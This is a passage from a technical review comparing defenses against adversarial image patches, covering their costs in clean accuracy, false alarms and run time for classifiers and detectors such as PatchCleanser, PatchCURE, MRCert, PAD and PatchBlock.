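| Feature norm clipping | 89.05 | 74.40 |
| AdvOD (adversarial training) | 93.72 | 91.56 |

Segment and Complete lowered the detector's score by 40 points on Faster R-CNN and 34 on FCOS when there was no attack, probably because its designers trained it on noise-like patches, which random textures resemble. As a result, it blanked out harmless clothes in this test and failed to protect against the adversarial ones. With each of the other five defenses in the study, both detectors scored within 2.3 points of their undefended scores.

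AdvOD scored higher than the undefended detector, but adversarial training may not be the only reason. Zhang and colleagues used an already trained model from an earlier project that two of them had worked on, so its starting network or training schedule may also differ from the undefended detector's. On the Inria photographs, AdvOD slightly lowered clean AP.

### Small receptive fields, missing pixels and training

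PatchGuard loses more than 20 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, and most of that loss probably comes from its network, BagNet. BagNet processes the image in pieces too small to relate distant parts of an object. The masking step reduces accuracy much less. On ImageNette, masking a window of features rarely changed the prediction.

Xiang and colleagues point out that robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a defense with 55% clean accuracy could certify at most 55% of images.

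De-randomized smoothing loses accuracy because each vote comes from a strip that shows less than a tenth of the image. The loss is larger when the images are harder to tell apart. Zhou and colleagues ran VOT, a voting defense of this kind, and PatchCURE on the same underlying network, with both set up for 16-pixel patches. VOT's clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower than PatchCURE's on the ten classes of ImageNette, 9.2 lower on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 lower on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

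Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it fits one set of weights to both clean and attacked images. The drop ranges from under one point for PBCAT on Inria to about six for Wu and colleagues' rectangle training on traffic signs. Interval bound propagation lowered clean accuracy by about 41 points on CIFAR-10 because its networks also had to keep the calculated ranges narrow.

### Whether certified defenses still cost much clean accuracy

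The common claim that certified defenses now reduce clean accuracy only slightly is true of PatchCleanser, which lost 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points on the three networks its designers tested. At 30 frames a second, a loss of 0.9 points would still mean about 970 more wrong answers an hour, if video frames were as hard to classify as ImageNet photographs.

MRCert's clean accuracy on ImageNet is within 0.3 points of PatchCURE's. ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard each lose less than 1.5 points of AP on VOC, COCO and KITTI. In one test, DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 4.0% of clean VOC images. At that rate, the camera above would produce 4,320 false alarms an hour.

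A vision transformer made voting on image strips much more accurate, but the method still loses more than ten points of clean accuracy on ImageNet. PatchDEMUX loses 5.8 points on COCO, where masks can hide small objects completely.

Defenses that raise alarms also lose clean accuracy when false alarms count as errors. One-mask agreement loses 13 points on ImageNet, and HiCert loses 40 at a threshold of 0.8.

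Low clean accuracy also means that more wrong labels can receive certificates, a danger that Zhou and colleagues point out for voting defenses.

### Run times in the benchmark

At 30 frames a second, a system has 33 milliseconds for each frame. None of the nine empirical defenses in the benchmark met that limit when processing one image at a time. Segment and Complete, the fastest, took about 44 milliseconds, or 23 frames a second. NutNet took about 71 milliseconds, or 14 frames a second. A faster computer or a lower frame rate could make either usable.

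PAD takes roughly 30 seconds per image, so an hour of video would take more than five weeks to process. Zheng and colleagues conclude that its practicality is limited. PAD protected the detectors no better on average than NutNet, so the extra time is hard to justify for live video. It could still be useful to an investigator checking a few photographs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute PAD's slowness to computing mutual information. Entropy is computed from how often each pixel value occurs in a window, and mutual information from how often each pair of values occurs. With 256 grey levels, there are 65,536 possible pairs. PAD also runs the Segment Anything Model on each image.

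### The price of masks

The number of predictions PatchCleanser makes varies with the image. If all 36 masked predictions agree, it stops. Each mask whose prediction differs from the majority can add another 36, so the worst case is 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 predictions. An attacker who can't change the label may therefore still slow the system down. Xiang and colleagues also describe a version with the same guarantee whose worst case grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but its clean accuracy is lower.

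PatchCURE saves time by running the early layers once and repeating only the later ones for each mask. Let s be the share of the network's computation in the early layers and k the number of masks. The cost of one round, measured in ordinary passes through the network, is roughly

cost = s + k(1 − s)

With 36 masks, the defense requires as much computation as 36 full passes through the network if every layer runs again for each mask, 18.5 if half the computation runs only once, and 4.5 if 90% does. These figures illustrate the design and are not measured speeds.

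The early layers need small receptive fields so that a patch corrupts only nearby features, which a mask can then remove. Restricting more of the network in this way makes the defense faster but gives the network less context for recognizing objects. If the whole network had small receptive fields, the defense would resemble PatchGuard.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PatchCURE's clean accuracy was 2.5 points below PatchCleanser's published figure, and its certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches was 8.7 points below. The networks and their training also differed, so PatchCURE's reduced computation may not explain the whole gap.

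The main drawback of MRCert's extra masks is lower certified accuracy, which is up to 14 points below PatchCURE's. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each. Zhou and colleagues list 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser and 41 for CrossCert.

MRCert's certification time is surprisingly short, since 36 mask positions give about 67,000 combinations of up to four masks. The test probably used fewer positions or stopped at the first changed answer, so the average may not reflect how long the slowest images take. Certification time also matters more for MRCert than for PatchCleanser, because MRCert is meant to certify images as they arrive, while PatchCleanser's operator can certify a set of test images once.

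### PatchBlock on embedded devices

PatchBlock, published in January 2026, runs on the CPU while the vision model runs on the GPU. It divides the image into windows and finds unusual ones using mutual information and an isolation forest, a method that looks for data points that are easy to separate from the rest. It then replaces those windows with simplified versions that keep 85–90% of the original information.

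On a laptop, PatchBlock raised a vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy against Brown and colleagues' patch from 0% to 77.9%, compared with 83.9% on clean images. With ResNet-50, it took 0.07 seconds per image on the laptop, 0.20 on the Jetson Orin embedded computer and 0.32 on the smaller Orin Nano. Jedi took 1.13 seconds and three times as much energy. Computing mutual information only between neighbouring windows cut that step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on the laptop, so mutual information need not be as slow to compute as it is in PAD.

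Person detection uses larger images and took 1.38 seconds on the Orin Nano. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time, though Chattopadhyay and colleagues call such times feasible for real-time use. They process two to four images together to keep both chips busy, which can raise the number of images processed per second but does not shorten the wait for any one image.

The paper also claims minimal loss of clean accuracy, but its results appear to give clean accuracy only for the undefended models. The omission matters because the published algorithm ranks the windows and always selects the most unusual ones, so it would alter part of every clean image.

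The evidence for robustness is limited too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defense, but they report no attack optimized against it. On the Inria photographs, PatchBlock raised the detection score from 14.28% to 92.86%. These figures match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small.
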